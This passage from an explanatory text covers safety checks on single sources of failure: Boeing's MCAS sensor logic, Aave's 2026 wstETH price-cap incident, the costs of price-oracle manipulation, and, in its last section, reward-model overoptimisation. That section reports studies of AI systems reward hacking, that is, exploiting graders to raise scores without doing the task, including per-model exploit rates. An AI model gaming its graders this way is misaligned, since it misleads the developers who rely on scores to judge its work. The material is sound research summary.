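starting from zero. If the previous value is 3°, the left sensor reads 3° and the right one suddenly reads 50°, the middle value is still 3°. A brief spike like those on Qantas flight 72 would therefore have no effect.

The FAA credits this rule with reducing the effect of small, oscillating errors, but it also limits the effect of any error in a single sensor. The middle of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so the result lies between the working sensor's reading and the previous result, whatever the faulty sensor reports. Since the calculation starts at zero, one faulty sensor can never push the result above the highest angle the working sensor has reported, or above zero if that angle is negative. It can only delay a change, as when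 the true angle falls from 12° to 8° while the faulty sensor stays at 12° and the software goes on using 12°. If the true angle falls below 6.5°, the two readings differ by more than 5.5° and the software soon turns MCAS off.

### Limits that work when both sensors are wrong

Comparing two sensors doesn't help if both give the same false reading, so the redesign also limits what MCAS can do. MCAS now activates only when the angle of attack rises past the threshold after the aircraft is in manual flight with the flaps up, so a reading that was already too high doesn't trigger it. Pilot trim pauses the command instead of resetting it, and the total stabilizer movement during one high-angle event can't exceed that of a single command. MCAS can activate again only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold.

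Someone who controlled both sensors could lower and raise the readings to create one event after another. A second limit covers this case. The software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the stabiliser moves a set amount from its position when MCAS first activated. At that limit, the pilots can still hold the aircraft level using the column alone.

This limit measures the harm directly, so a series of small movements counts the same as one large one. It also uses the stabiliser's measured position, which a false angle-of-attack reading can't alter. However, the starting position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the threshold, so widely spaced activations could avoid the limit. MCAS does move the stabiliser back after each event, and the pilots would have time to correct its position. The FAA doesn't expect the limit ever to be needed.

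Boeing tested the design in a simulator with four airline crews, a small sample. Each crew flew at least four of seven failure scenarios. The scenarios included sensor errors on both sides of the comparison's 5.5-degree threshold, one too small for it to detect and one of 40 degrees.

### When one sensor fails

If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, such as a broken wire, it stops using that sensor and runs MCAS on the other alone, without the comparison or the middle-value rule. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight "extremely improbable". If one did occur, any resulting activation would still be limited to a single command.

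Independence matters here because even a small share of common-cause failures would make a double failure far more likely. Weather is one possible common cause. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company Airplanes* covers certain 727s, 757s and 767s on which ice had stopped the angle-of-attack vanes from moving.

The assumption is worth very little against an adversary, because the same person can cause both failures. The rule even makes the attack easier, because an attacker can cut one sensor's wire and falsify the other sensor instead of making both report the same false angle. The crew might not learn of the lost sensor until they run a checklist during the descent. In this case, the limit of one command per event and the difficulty of reaching the sensors protect the aircraft.

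A repair shop had miscalibrated the angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air flight, and a shop that repairs both of an aircraft's sensors could introduce the same error into each. After the crashes, the manufacturer added an independent final check to its repair instructions. Airlines also had to move each sensor's vane to a known position and verify the reading before the aircraft returned to service.

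A designer worried about sabotage could turn MCAS off whenever either sensor failed, since the aircraft can fly without it. Boeing kept it running because a sensor is much more likely to be lost by accident, and pilots are then better off with MCAS. In 2020, the British Airline Pilots Association suggested adding a third sensor, according to AirInsight. The software could then still compare two sensors after losing one, but two out of three can freeze together, as happened on the flight from Bilbao.

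### Monitors that affect one another

The redesign also checks for faults in the aircraft's two flight control computers. Each computer now calculates what the stabiliser command should be and compares the result with the commands from both. A computer blocks the other's commands if they are wrong for a total of one second. Both calculations use the same sensor data, so this check can detect a faulty computer but not a false sensor reading.

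Adding monitors created new problems. During test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers had received slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software. To reduce false alarms from another monitor, Boeing made the standby computer use the active computer's elevator commands directly. This reduced the false alarms by making the two computers' calculations more alike, but it also made the calculations less independent, because a fault in the active computer could now corrupt the standby's calculation. Boeing therefore added another monitor to check those commands.

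### How Aave's price cap works

Aave is the largest lending program on blockchains. One form of collateral it accepts is wstETH, a token that earns rewards for helping to run the Ethereum network. Each wstETH can be exchanged for a slowly growing amount of another token, stETH, whose value follows that of ether. An attacker who briefly inflated this exchange rate could borrow more than the collateral was worth and abandon it. Aave therefore limits the rate it will accept:

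cap = reference ratio + allowed growth per second × seconds since the reference time

If the live rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead.

The cap loosens as the reference ages, because the allowed growth is faster than the real growth. If the cap may rise by 9.68% a year and the true rate rises by 3.1%, the cap is about 6% too high after one year. Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, a 2025 proposal to the token holders who govern Aave, recommended automatic updates. By its calculation, monthly updates would keep the cap within about 0.7% of the true rate. Chaos Labs, a risk-management company working for Aave, would run the program that calculated the updates.

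With automatic updates, the cap's settings became another source that could be wrong. The proposal therefore also limited changes in the reference ratio to 5% every 14 days. In the version that went live, the ratio could rise by at most 3% every three days.

### The update of 10 March 2026

The program first updated the cap on 10 March 2026, about two hours after it was authorised, according to *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) by LlamaRisk, another company that advises Aave on risk. The stored ratio, 1.1572, dated from early 2024. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains that the program correctly calculated a new ratio of 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier. This was a rise of 6.1%, about twice the limit.

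The contract, the blockchain program that enforces the limit, rejected the update. Live Bitcoin News' *Aave fixes stETH oracle bug that triggered 700k in liquidations* (2026) reports that the updating program then submitted the highest ratio the contract would allow, about 1.1919 (1.1572 × 1.03). But the updating program set the reference time to seven days earlier, as if the full update had gone through.

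Seven days of allowed growth added only about 0.002, so the cap was roughly 1.1939, while the market rate was about 1.229. Aave therefore began to value wstETH about 2.85% too low, even though its underlying price feed was correct.

Either the ratio or the reference time would have been harmless if the other had matched it. With the full ratio of 1.2282, the cap would have been about 1.230, just above the market rate. With the lower ratio of 1.1919, a reference time about four months in the past would have allowed enough growth for the cap to reach the market rate.

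None of the blockchain's checks tested the price that the two settings would produce together. Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, which proposed the software that applies the updates, describes checks on how often a setting changes and whether the new value is within an allowed range. The new ratio passed because it had risen by no more than 3%.

### Who lost and who gained

A fall of 2.85% would be harmless to most borrowers. But Aave allows larger loans when the loan and the collateral normally move together, as ether and wstETH do, and some borrowers had borrowed close to the limit. Aave gives each loan a health factor, which is the amount of the collateral's value that counts towards the loan, divided by the debt. When it falls below 1, anyone can repay part of the debt and take collateral in return. The price change lowered a health factor of 1.02 to about 0.99.

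LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations in the next two minutes, which repaid $26.6 million of debt and affected 34 accounts and 10,938 wstETH. These liquidations happened before anyone could react. Chaos Labs paused further updates after about an hour and a half, and the price was wrong for just over four hours.

Liquidators gained because they received collateral at the false price, plus a 1% bonus. A liquidator who repaid 100 ether of debt received wstETH worth about 104 ether on the open market. Borrowers lost about 499 ether to liquidators and Aave's fees, of which 382 came from the false price and the rest from bonuses. Aave was left with no unpaid loans.

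TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, proposed refunding the borrowers about 513 ether. Aave had already recovered about 155 ether, and one of the traders later returned another 41.62, leaving Aave's treasury to pay about 317. One forum member supported the refunds but wanted the company responsible to repay the treasury, arguing that Aave's contractors would otherwise have no financial reason to test their work properly.

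Most of the recovered money came from an auction in which traders competed to place their liquidations immediately after the update. Under the auction's rules, 90% of the winning trader's payment went to whoever had sent the update. A computer run by Chainlink had sent it and received about 141 ether, which Chainlink agreed to return. If an attacker had been sending the updates, the same rule would have paid them for sending a bad one.

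### Was the design at fault?

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* says the incident "did not reflect a flaw" in the design of the cap or the updating program, and attributes it to mismatched settings. In a later reply in *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator but called the problem a narrow edge case. It said the stored ratio had not been updated for more than a year. It also said the mismatch could not arise with regular updates, because the wstETH rate normally changes by less than 0.1% a week.

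LlamaRisk (2026) disagreed in *Post-Mortem*. It argued that the program should have accounted for the contract's 3% limit, which was fixed and publicly known, and that the failure would have occurred in any simulation of the update. Both points are correct, although LlamaRisk had an interest in the outcome because it was asking for the power to approve such updates itself.

Old ratios were not rare at Aave either, so it is hard to regard the failure as an edge case. In April, LlamaRisk (2026) listed 21 cases in which a cap had drifted too far from the true rate or soon would. In 17 of them, LlamaRisk's proposed ratio was more than 3% above the stored one, so the procedure used on 10 March could have hit the same limit. LlamaRisk had chosen the worst cases, but the first update to any of them had to start from an old ratio.

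Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, pointed out that Chaos Labs' system had processed more than 1,200 sets of updates without problems. But those updates had not come from this program, which failed the first time it ran. Rekt's *Aave*, by an anonymous author, repeats an unconfirmed report that the program had calculated a similar mismatch a month earlier, before it was connected to Aave.

The incident involved no attacker, but an attacker who took control of the updating program could have made the same change deliberately and then liquidated the borrowers. The 3% limit wouldn't have prevented this, because it was designed to stop the ratio from rising too fast, and the harm came from a ratio that was too low. LlamaRisk suggests that before approving any such program, Aave should work out what would happen if the program made the most extreme update its limits allow.

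### Checking the result

A single check that rejected any update putting the cap below the current exchange rate would have prevented the liquidations. Chaos Labs said it would add a check like this, with a margin for expected growth. It also planned to choose a reference time that matched the ratio the contract would accept.

An attacker could interfere with this check by inflating the live rate, which would make a correct update look too low. The contract would then reject the update and keep the old cap, which is tolerable as long as the old cap isn't too loose.

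A similar check could have helped Moonwell, another lending program, a month earlier. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* describes how Moonwell used the ratio between two tokens as a dollar price, and so valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. The mistake left it with $1.8 million of unpaid loans.

Delaying the update would also have helped. According to Rekt, the new settings took effect one block after Chaos Labs submitted them, without human review. The true rate barely changes in a day, so Aave could have held the update for 24 hours with almost no downside, giving someone time to compare the new cap with the market.

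Forum members also asked for a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations if the price dropped abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that the breaker could interfere with the cap, which sometimes has to be below the live rate to reject an inflated one. The two safeguards do conflict if the breaker compares the cap with the live rate, because a cap below the live rate can mean either that the rate is too high or that the cap is too low.

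A breaker could avoid the conflict by tripping only when the price that Aave uses falls sharply while the live rate hardly moves. This happened on 10 March, when the price fell by 2.84% from one block to the next. Such a breaker would not interfere with the cap's normal work, because when an attacker inflates the live rate, Aave's price rises slightly or stays the same. It would still allow liquidations after a genuine fall in the exchange rate.

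### Settings that nobody updates

Leaving the caps alone was not safe either. LlamaRisk's April list included reference ratios up to 810 days old. The loosest cap, for the token sUSDe, was 52% above the true exchange rate, so an attacker could have inflated the rate by about half before the cap took effect. LlamaRisk proposed new reference values for all 21 and a much lower growth allowance for sUSDe.

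By then, Aave was losing the companies that maintained these settings. BGD Labs, which had designed the cap, left on 1 April, and Chaos Labs announced its departure soon afterwards, according to yyctrader's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*. Chaos Labs said in *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave* that it had done the work at a loss for three years.

During the incident, Chaos Labs cut the amount of wstETH that users could borrow to one token in each of the two affected markets. ACI, in *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime*, proposed restoring the old limits of 180,000 and 70,000 once the price was correct again. In June, three months after the incident, LlamaRisk (2026) found that both limits were still one token.

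## When manipulating a price feed pays

The traders who liquidated Aave's borrowers in March 2026 profited from a false price that arose by accident. A trader can also create a false price deliberately, by buying or selling enough of a token to move its market price. This costs money, and on some exchanges anyone can calculate how much. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, use such calculations to state the condition under which an attacker who wants money has no reason to try. The cost of moving the price by a given factor and holding it there until the agent has responded (C in the first section's inequality) must be far higher than the attacker's possible gain from the response (G).

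### Real trades at artificial prices

Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* distinguishes two kinds of bad price. An oracle that reports $70 for a token trading at $100 is wrong. But if someone buys the token until it trades at $200 everywhere, an oracle that reports $200 is correct. Signatures don't help against this kind of manipulation, and neither does taking the median of many honest nodes, because they all report the same price. The distinction is sound, although Chainlink sells oracles and so has an interest in blaming the market.

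Mango Markets, a blockchain program for trading and lending, lost about $110 million to price manipulation in October 2022. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Avraham Eisenberg was both buyer and seller in trades that raised the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to borrow other tokens, and later returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

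A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. In May 2025 the judge threw out the commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. The program also measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg hadn't misstated it. Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that "borrow" implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide set conditions that applied to borrowers until they repaid. Because the law is so unsettled, a lender can't confidently estimate qF, the expected penalty, and would do better to make the attack unprofitable without relying on it.

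Price-manipulation attacks are becoming more common. TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) counts 32 in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any previous full year. They made up about one in eight hacks, up from one in 17 in 2022, although their share of the money stolen stayed flat.

### What it costs to move a price

Many tokens trade on automated exchanges, where a program holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by formula. In the simplest design, the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, the price is y/x, and every trade must leave the product xy unchanged (apart from fees). Buying tokens adds dollars to the pool and removes tokens, so the price rises.

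To multiply the price by m without changing the product, the buyer must multiply the dollar side by √m and divide the token side by √m. The buyer therefore pays

y(√m − 1)

and receives x(1 − 1/√m) tokens, which were worth y(1 − 1/√m) dollars before the trade. If other traders then bring the price back to where it started, the buyer is left with tokens at their old value and has lost the difference:

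y(√m + 1/√m − 2)

Suppose a pool holds $1 million and a million tokens, so that each token costs $1. An attacker can double the price by buying about 293,000 tokens for about $414,000. Once the price returns to $1, those tokens are worth about $121,000 less than the attacker paid. That money goes to the traders who brought the price back down by selling tokens to the pool for more than $1 each.

The loss almost disappears if the attacker can sell before anyone else does. Selling the 293,000 tokens back into the same pool returns the $414,000, apart from fees. With a fee of 0.3% on each trade, the round trip costs roughly $2,000.

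On a blockchain, an attacker can often guarantee being first, because a single transaction can contain several steps and nobody else can trade between them. The attacker can buy the tokens, make the agent act on the high price, and sell the tokens in one transaction. The attacker doesn't need to have $414,000. Some lenders offer flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction. The exchange's fees are therefore almost the only protection for an agent that acts on a pool's price at a single instant.

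### Borrowing against the inflated price

Even when the attacker can't reverse the trade, a lender that accepts the token as collateral can make the attack pay. At the new price, the tokens the attacker bought are worth √m times what they cost. If the lender will lend a fraction c of the collateral's value, the attacker can borrow

c√m

dollars for every dollar spent, keep the loan and abandon the tokens. With c at 50%, the attacker breaks even when the price has quadrupled. Raising the price 25-fold would take $4 million in the example and allow a loan of $10 million.

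This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the pool. An attacker needs more money up front to attack a deeper pool, but also gets more tokens from it to borrow against. If the lender has enough to lend and the price stays high until the loan goes through, the attack pays at any depth.

Tectonic, the largest lender on the Cronos blockchain, accepted its own token, TONIC, as collateral for loans of up to 20% of the token's value. By this formula, an attacker would have to raise the price 25-fold to break even. On 30 August 2026 an attacker raised it about 100-fold in 20 minutes and borrowed an estimated $75 million. If all the buying had taken place in a constant-product pool, the attacker would have borrowed two dollars for each dollar spent. TRM Labs notes that only about $305,000 worth of TONIC was traded in the week before the attack.

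### Averages over time

Many lenders use a time-weighted average price instead of the latest price. The exchange keeps a running total of each price multiplied by the number of seconds it lasted. To get the average over a window, the agent subtracts the total at the start from the total at the end and divides by the window's length. This provides redundancy by treating the same market at different moments as separate sources. To move the average, an attacker has to distort the price at many moments, or distort it severely at one. According to *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), Angeris and Chitra in 2020 worked out the conditions under which manipulating such an average costs more than it is worth.

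If the lender averages the price in the same $1 million pool over 30 minutes, on a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds, the average covers 150 blocks. If other traders restore the price after every block, doubling it 150 times costs 150 × $121,000, or about $18.2 million. The attacker would lose less, about $10.4 million, by raising the price to 151 times its normal level for a single block, which also doubles the average: (149 × 1 + 151)/150 = 2. Averaging still makes the attack about 85 times as expensive as doubling the price once.

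The single spike is cheaper because, as Müller and colleagues show, each further increase in the price costs more than the last until the price has tripled, and less after that. Taking the median of the 150 prices would rule out the spike, because the attacker would have to distort more than half the blocks. Doubling the median would cost about $9.2 million, slightly less than doubling the average, but raising it tenfold would cost about $112 million, compared with $35 million for the average.

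Averaging makes the agent slow to respond to real changes. If a token's true price halves instantly, a 30-minute average will have fallen by only a quarter after 15 minutes. During that time, people can borrow against collateral that the lender overvalues. A longer window makes an attack more expensive, but it also lengthens the delay. *Ormer* (2024) describes an oracle that estimates a median instead. It reports that, in tests on several token pairs, the oracle reduced the delay by 49.3% and the average price error by 15.3%.

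A window that is too short gives little protection, and *ACon²* (2022) attributes an attack on the lender Inverse Finance to one. The paper also cites research on attackers who collude with miners, who choose the order of transactions on some blockchains. If a miner puts the attacker's sale at the front of the next block, the false price lasts for a whole block and the attacker can still reverse the trade before anyone else trades. The $10.4 million loss then shrinks to fees and whatever the miner charges.

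These costs also depend on other traders noticing the false price and having tokens to sell. In a market nobody is watching, the attacker can set the price once and leave it there.

### One trade worth five dollars

On 22 February 2026, an attacker used such a market to take about $10.2 million from a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain. The pool accepted USTRY, a token backed by US government debt and worth about $1.05. The pool's oracle, Reflector, averaged trades on Stellar's exchange over 300 seconds and gave larger trades more weight. According to Halborn, a blockchain security firm, the only market maker for USTRY had withdrawn its offers, and nobody had traded the token for 15 minutes.

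The attacker offered USTRY for sale from one account at an absurdly high price and used another to buy 0.05 of a token at about $106.70 per token, for a total of just over $5. Reflector reports a weighted average of trade prices, and this was the only trade to average, so it reported about $106.73. Halborn says the oracle worked as designed.

The lender also had an anomaly check, which should have rejected any change of more than 10%. But Blockaid's *73% Quarantined* explains that the check compared each price only with the previous window's price. The false price lasted for two windows, so the check measured no change in the second. The thermometer check described earlier had the same weakness, because it compared each reading with the last one received.

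The attacker then borrowed 61 million XLM, Stellar's own currency, and $1 million in a dollar token. The loan had a health factor of about 1.1, so the lender must have valued the collateral at $11.2 million or more. At the false price, $11.2 million equaled about 105,000 tokens, which were really worth about $110,000. Apart from fees, the attacker's main expense was probably the abandoned collateral, and the loan was worth up to 90 times as much.

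### Liquidations from a 2.8% move

An attacker who lowers a price can profit from liquidations, and the price may not have to move far. The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million* describes a suspected case from 25 August 2026. Pendle, a program, splits an interest-earning token into a yield token, which collects the interest until a set date, and a principal token, which approaches a fixed value by that date. Traders were borrowing against the principal tokens on Morpho, a lending program, and many had used the loans to buy more of the tokens and borrow again. Some had health factors of 1.03, so they could be liquidated if the price fell by about 3%.

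The pool that set the price held about $9 million, while the larger of the two affected lending markets had $71 million in loans outstanding. Heavy purchases of yield tokens from one wallet pushed principal tokens into the pool and lowered their price. The feed's 15-minute average fell by 2.8%. In the next 14 minutes, liquidators repaid $36.1 million of debt and took 38.6 million principal tokens, each due to be worth about $1 in December.

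A pseudonymous analyst, 0scar, says the buyer and the main liquidator were the same party, because one had repeatedly paid the other's transaction fees. 0scar estimates the profit at $360,000 or more. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and none of the companies involved has said that manipulation occurred. Pendle and Steakhouse Financial, the firm that configured the feed, both say it worked as intended.

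Under the cost formula, an attacker's loss on a small price change is roughly proportional to the square of the change, which suggests why so small a move is dangerous. In a constant-product pool with $1 million on the dollar side, an attacker who moves the price 2.8% loses about $200 when other traders reverse the move. Repeating it in each of the 75 blocks that make up 15 minutes would cost about $15,000, plus fees. Pendle's pools use a different formula, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a time average protects much less when borrowers have left themselves a 3% margin than when the attacker has to double the price.

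Steakhouse's feed took the lower of the market average and a value that rose along a fixed schedule. Using the schedule alone would have prevented these liquidations, since nobody can move it by trading. But a price set without market data would not reflect real losses in value. The Defiant reports that in March a fixed price valued one token at $1.13 while it was trading at $0.63, which left a single lender with more than $10 million in unpaid loans. Steakhouse's choice protected the lenders, who lost nothing, at the borrowers' expense.

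### Lowering the gain and raising the cost

A cap on borrowing limits the attacker's gain directly. In the $1 million pool with c at 50%, an attacker who buys the collateral from the pool must borrow at least $1 million to break even, so the attack can't make money if the lender never lends more than that against the token. An attacker who got some of the tokens elsewhere at $1 could profit from a slightly smaller loan, so the cap should be well below $1 million. It would have to be far lower if the attacker could sell leftover tokens back at the inflated price, which is one reason to combine a cap with a time average.

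A cap might have had little effect on Tectonic's honest users. They deposited only about $26,000 worth of TONIC as collateral in all of August, yet the token could support a loan of $75 million.

The cap should apply to the assets that leave the lender rather than to deposits. A deposit limit of $100,000 worth of TONIC, set as a number of tokens at the normal price, would still have allowed a $2 million loan once the price had risen 100-fold. Deposit limits can also be bypassed. BlockSec, another security firm, analysed a March 2026 attack on a lender that capped how much of a thinly traded token users could deposit. The attacker transferred tokens straight to the lending program without depositing them, which raised the value of each existing deposit about 3.81 times.

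Halborn recommends minimum levels of liquidity and trading volume. If Reflector had ignored any window with less than $10,000 of trading, a $5 trade would not have set the price. However, an attacker who owns both accounts can trade $10,000 back and forth for little more than the fees. Before an attack on the Drift exchange in April 2026, the attacker created a token and traded it this way to give it a price history near $1. TRM Labs considers this less important to the theft than deceiving the people who controlled Drift's administrative keys.

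Market depth, the amount that other people are offering to buy and sell near the current price, is harder to fake than volume because the attacker has to trade through their offers. A lender has to keep checking depth because it can disappear after the lender approves a token. USTRY's depth vanished when one firm withdrew. A sensible response to low depth is to stop new loans against the token but keep liquidations running.

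Reading several pools makes an attack more expensive if the oracle weights the pools by size. Suppose two pools hold $100,000 each on the dollar side and a third holds $10 million. If the oracle takes a plain median of the three prices, an attacker can double it by moving the two small pools, and loses about $24,000. If each pool's weight is proportional to its dollars, the attacker has to move the large pool and loses about $1.2 million. Müller and colleagues prove that no other weights for the median would make the cheapest attack more expensive. If traders instantly even out prices between the pools, the attacker has to move all of them, and the choice of average or median no longer affects the cost.

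An attacker also gains less if someone can recover the money. Stellar's main validators, the operators who confirm transactions, blocked accounts holding about $7.3 million of the stolen XLM. Cronos has at most 100 validators. They halted the blockchain within minutes of the Tectonic attack and later restored it to an earlier state, which reversed all but about $6 million of the theft. Recovery works only when a small group can agree quickly and the money hasn't moved to another blockchain.

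### Attackers the calculation leaves out

A lender that compares the cost of an attack only with its own possible losses may underestimate the attacker's gain. Suppose ten lenders use the same $1 million pool and each caps its loans at $50,000. Doubling the price would lose the attacker $121,000, which is more than any one lender offers but less than the $500,000 available from all ten. The attacker could also profit from bets made elsewhere, such as a bet that the lender's own token would fall when news of the attack came out. The lender usually can't see those bets, a problem that also affects the voting deposits Liu and colleagues propose for prediction markets.

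The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't want money. A competitor or a hostile government might accept a loss of $121,000, or of $10 million, to put a lender out of business. The deposits and other assets held in Tectonic fell from about $122 million to $3 million within days. Stopping Cronos interrupted everyone who used it, and restoring the earlier state erased other people's transactions along with the attacker's. An attacker who wanted disruption could have counted all of that as a success without keeping any of the loan. Making manipulation more expensive only reduces the number of people who can afford it, but a cap on lending limits the lender's loss whatever the attacker wants.

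## Graders as the single source: reward models and AI judges

A grader's scores can mislead an AI system even if nobody is trying to manipulate them, because optimising the system for high scores also favours outputs that the grader overrates. Manipulating a price, by contrast, takes someone who wants to do it and has the money.

### How a score steers an AI system

Many graders are reward models, which developers train on human choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Others are AI judges, general-purpose language models prompted to score or compare answers. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automated tests.

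Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers to a question and delivers the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to train the system, making it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well.

Suppose a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring answer then favours both good answers and overrated ones. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, error accounts on average for half of the winning score's excess over the mean. Quality still improves in this case, but by less than the score does. The result is worse if the grader badly overrates the highest-scoring answers.

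In a well-known example recounted in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect points by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race, though nobody had set up the lagoon to mislead it.

### Quality rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, even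 though the smaller model's score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which shows how far the system has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, take each answer the new system gives, find the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and average the results. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n sampling was close to

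d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at about 147 answers per question and keep falling after that. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

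Larger reward models and more training labels gave better results. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. These results only show how a small reward model departs from a large one, so they don't include any mistakes the large one makes about what people prefer.

Some training methods use human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still starts from the same rise and fall, and notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the effect of more preference data.

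### Recent measurements

Raising a score without doing the task well is usually called reward hacking. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one written to exploit the grader. Overall, the models gave the good answer the higher score in 68% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, but results on particular tricks were much worse. On "hedge stripping", one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of trick.

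Other studies measure how often AI agents exploit a grader when they get the chance. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of only 0.6%. R1-Zero is V3 with additional reinforcement learning, so the comparison suggests that training on scores led it to look for exploits. But this is one pair of models on one benchmark, and the survey warns against combining rates from different tests.

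A model that exploits no loopholes on one benchmark may still exploit them on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that how often a model exploited one kind did not predict how often it exploited others. Exploitation rates also varied widely among loopholes of the same kind, partly because some were easier to find.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models three times on each of 20 tasks and found signs of reward hacking on 18 of the tasks. More models tended to attempt reward hacking on harder tasks. Some of the signs were innocent. On one task, for example, the models inspected the build configuration because they had to repair a broken build system. The paper also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones.

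### Groups of reward models

If different graders make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one grader's mistakes should get a lower score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with groups of five reward models. In some runs, they also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs, because human raters often disagree.

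They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four graders give an answer a score of 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. Its average is 3, which would beat an answer that all five score at 2.5. The other two rules would choose the second answer, because the first answer's lowest score is 2 and its average minus half the variance is 1.

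When five graders score an answer, taking the lowest score prevents overrating as long as at least one grader is right, whereas taking the median requires at least three to be right. But with the lowest score, one unfairly harsh grader can give a good answer a bad result.

With best-of-n sampling, the lowest-score and disagreement rules showed no over-optimisation, even when choosing among 12,500 answers, but the plain average did when some labels were wrong. All three rules improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it by themselves.

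Coste and colleagues' five graders were copies of one language model, each trained further on the same preference data in a different random order. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether more varied graders would do better. They trained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two graders built on different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

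On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single grader beat those of the original system 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five graders that shared a language model and 90% for five that didn't.

Some errors survived even in the more varied groups of graders. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original post. In another task, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every grader in the group rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that when answers move far from the training data, all the graders extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

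### What disagreement cannot reveal

Comparing graders' scores can reveal an error only if the graders disagree. If five graders all give an answer 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every grader overrating it by 3. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the general result that an error shared by all the graders can't be measured from their scores alone.

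They also show how optimisation uses up the benefit of having several graders. If each grader's error has variance σ², the error in the group's average has variance v = σ²/(effective votes), where effective votes are calculated with the formula Kohli applied to AI judges.

When the group chooses the best of K answers, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the group's average error. This limit assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and it leaves out any error that applies equally to every answer. Suppose each grader's error has a standard deviation σ of 1, and the average correlation between graders' errors is 0.4, close to what Kohli measured. With 32 answers, the limit is 2.6 for one grader and 1.9 for five. With about 780 answers, the limit for five graders rises to 2.6. A hundred graders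 would do only a little better than five, because the correlation caps the number of effective votes.

Afrin and Shihab tried groups of up to five graders on maths problems, where they could check every answer exactly. A group of five overstated quality much less than a single grader, but it chose a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often. For about 37% of the test problems, at least one of the 32 candidate answers was right, but choosing by the five graders' average score found a right one for only 10%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than averaging. The answers came from a small model that was right only 3% of the time, so a stronger model might give different results.

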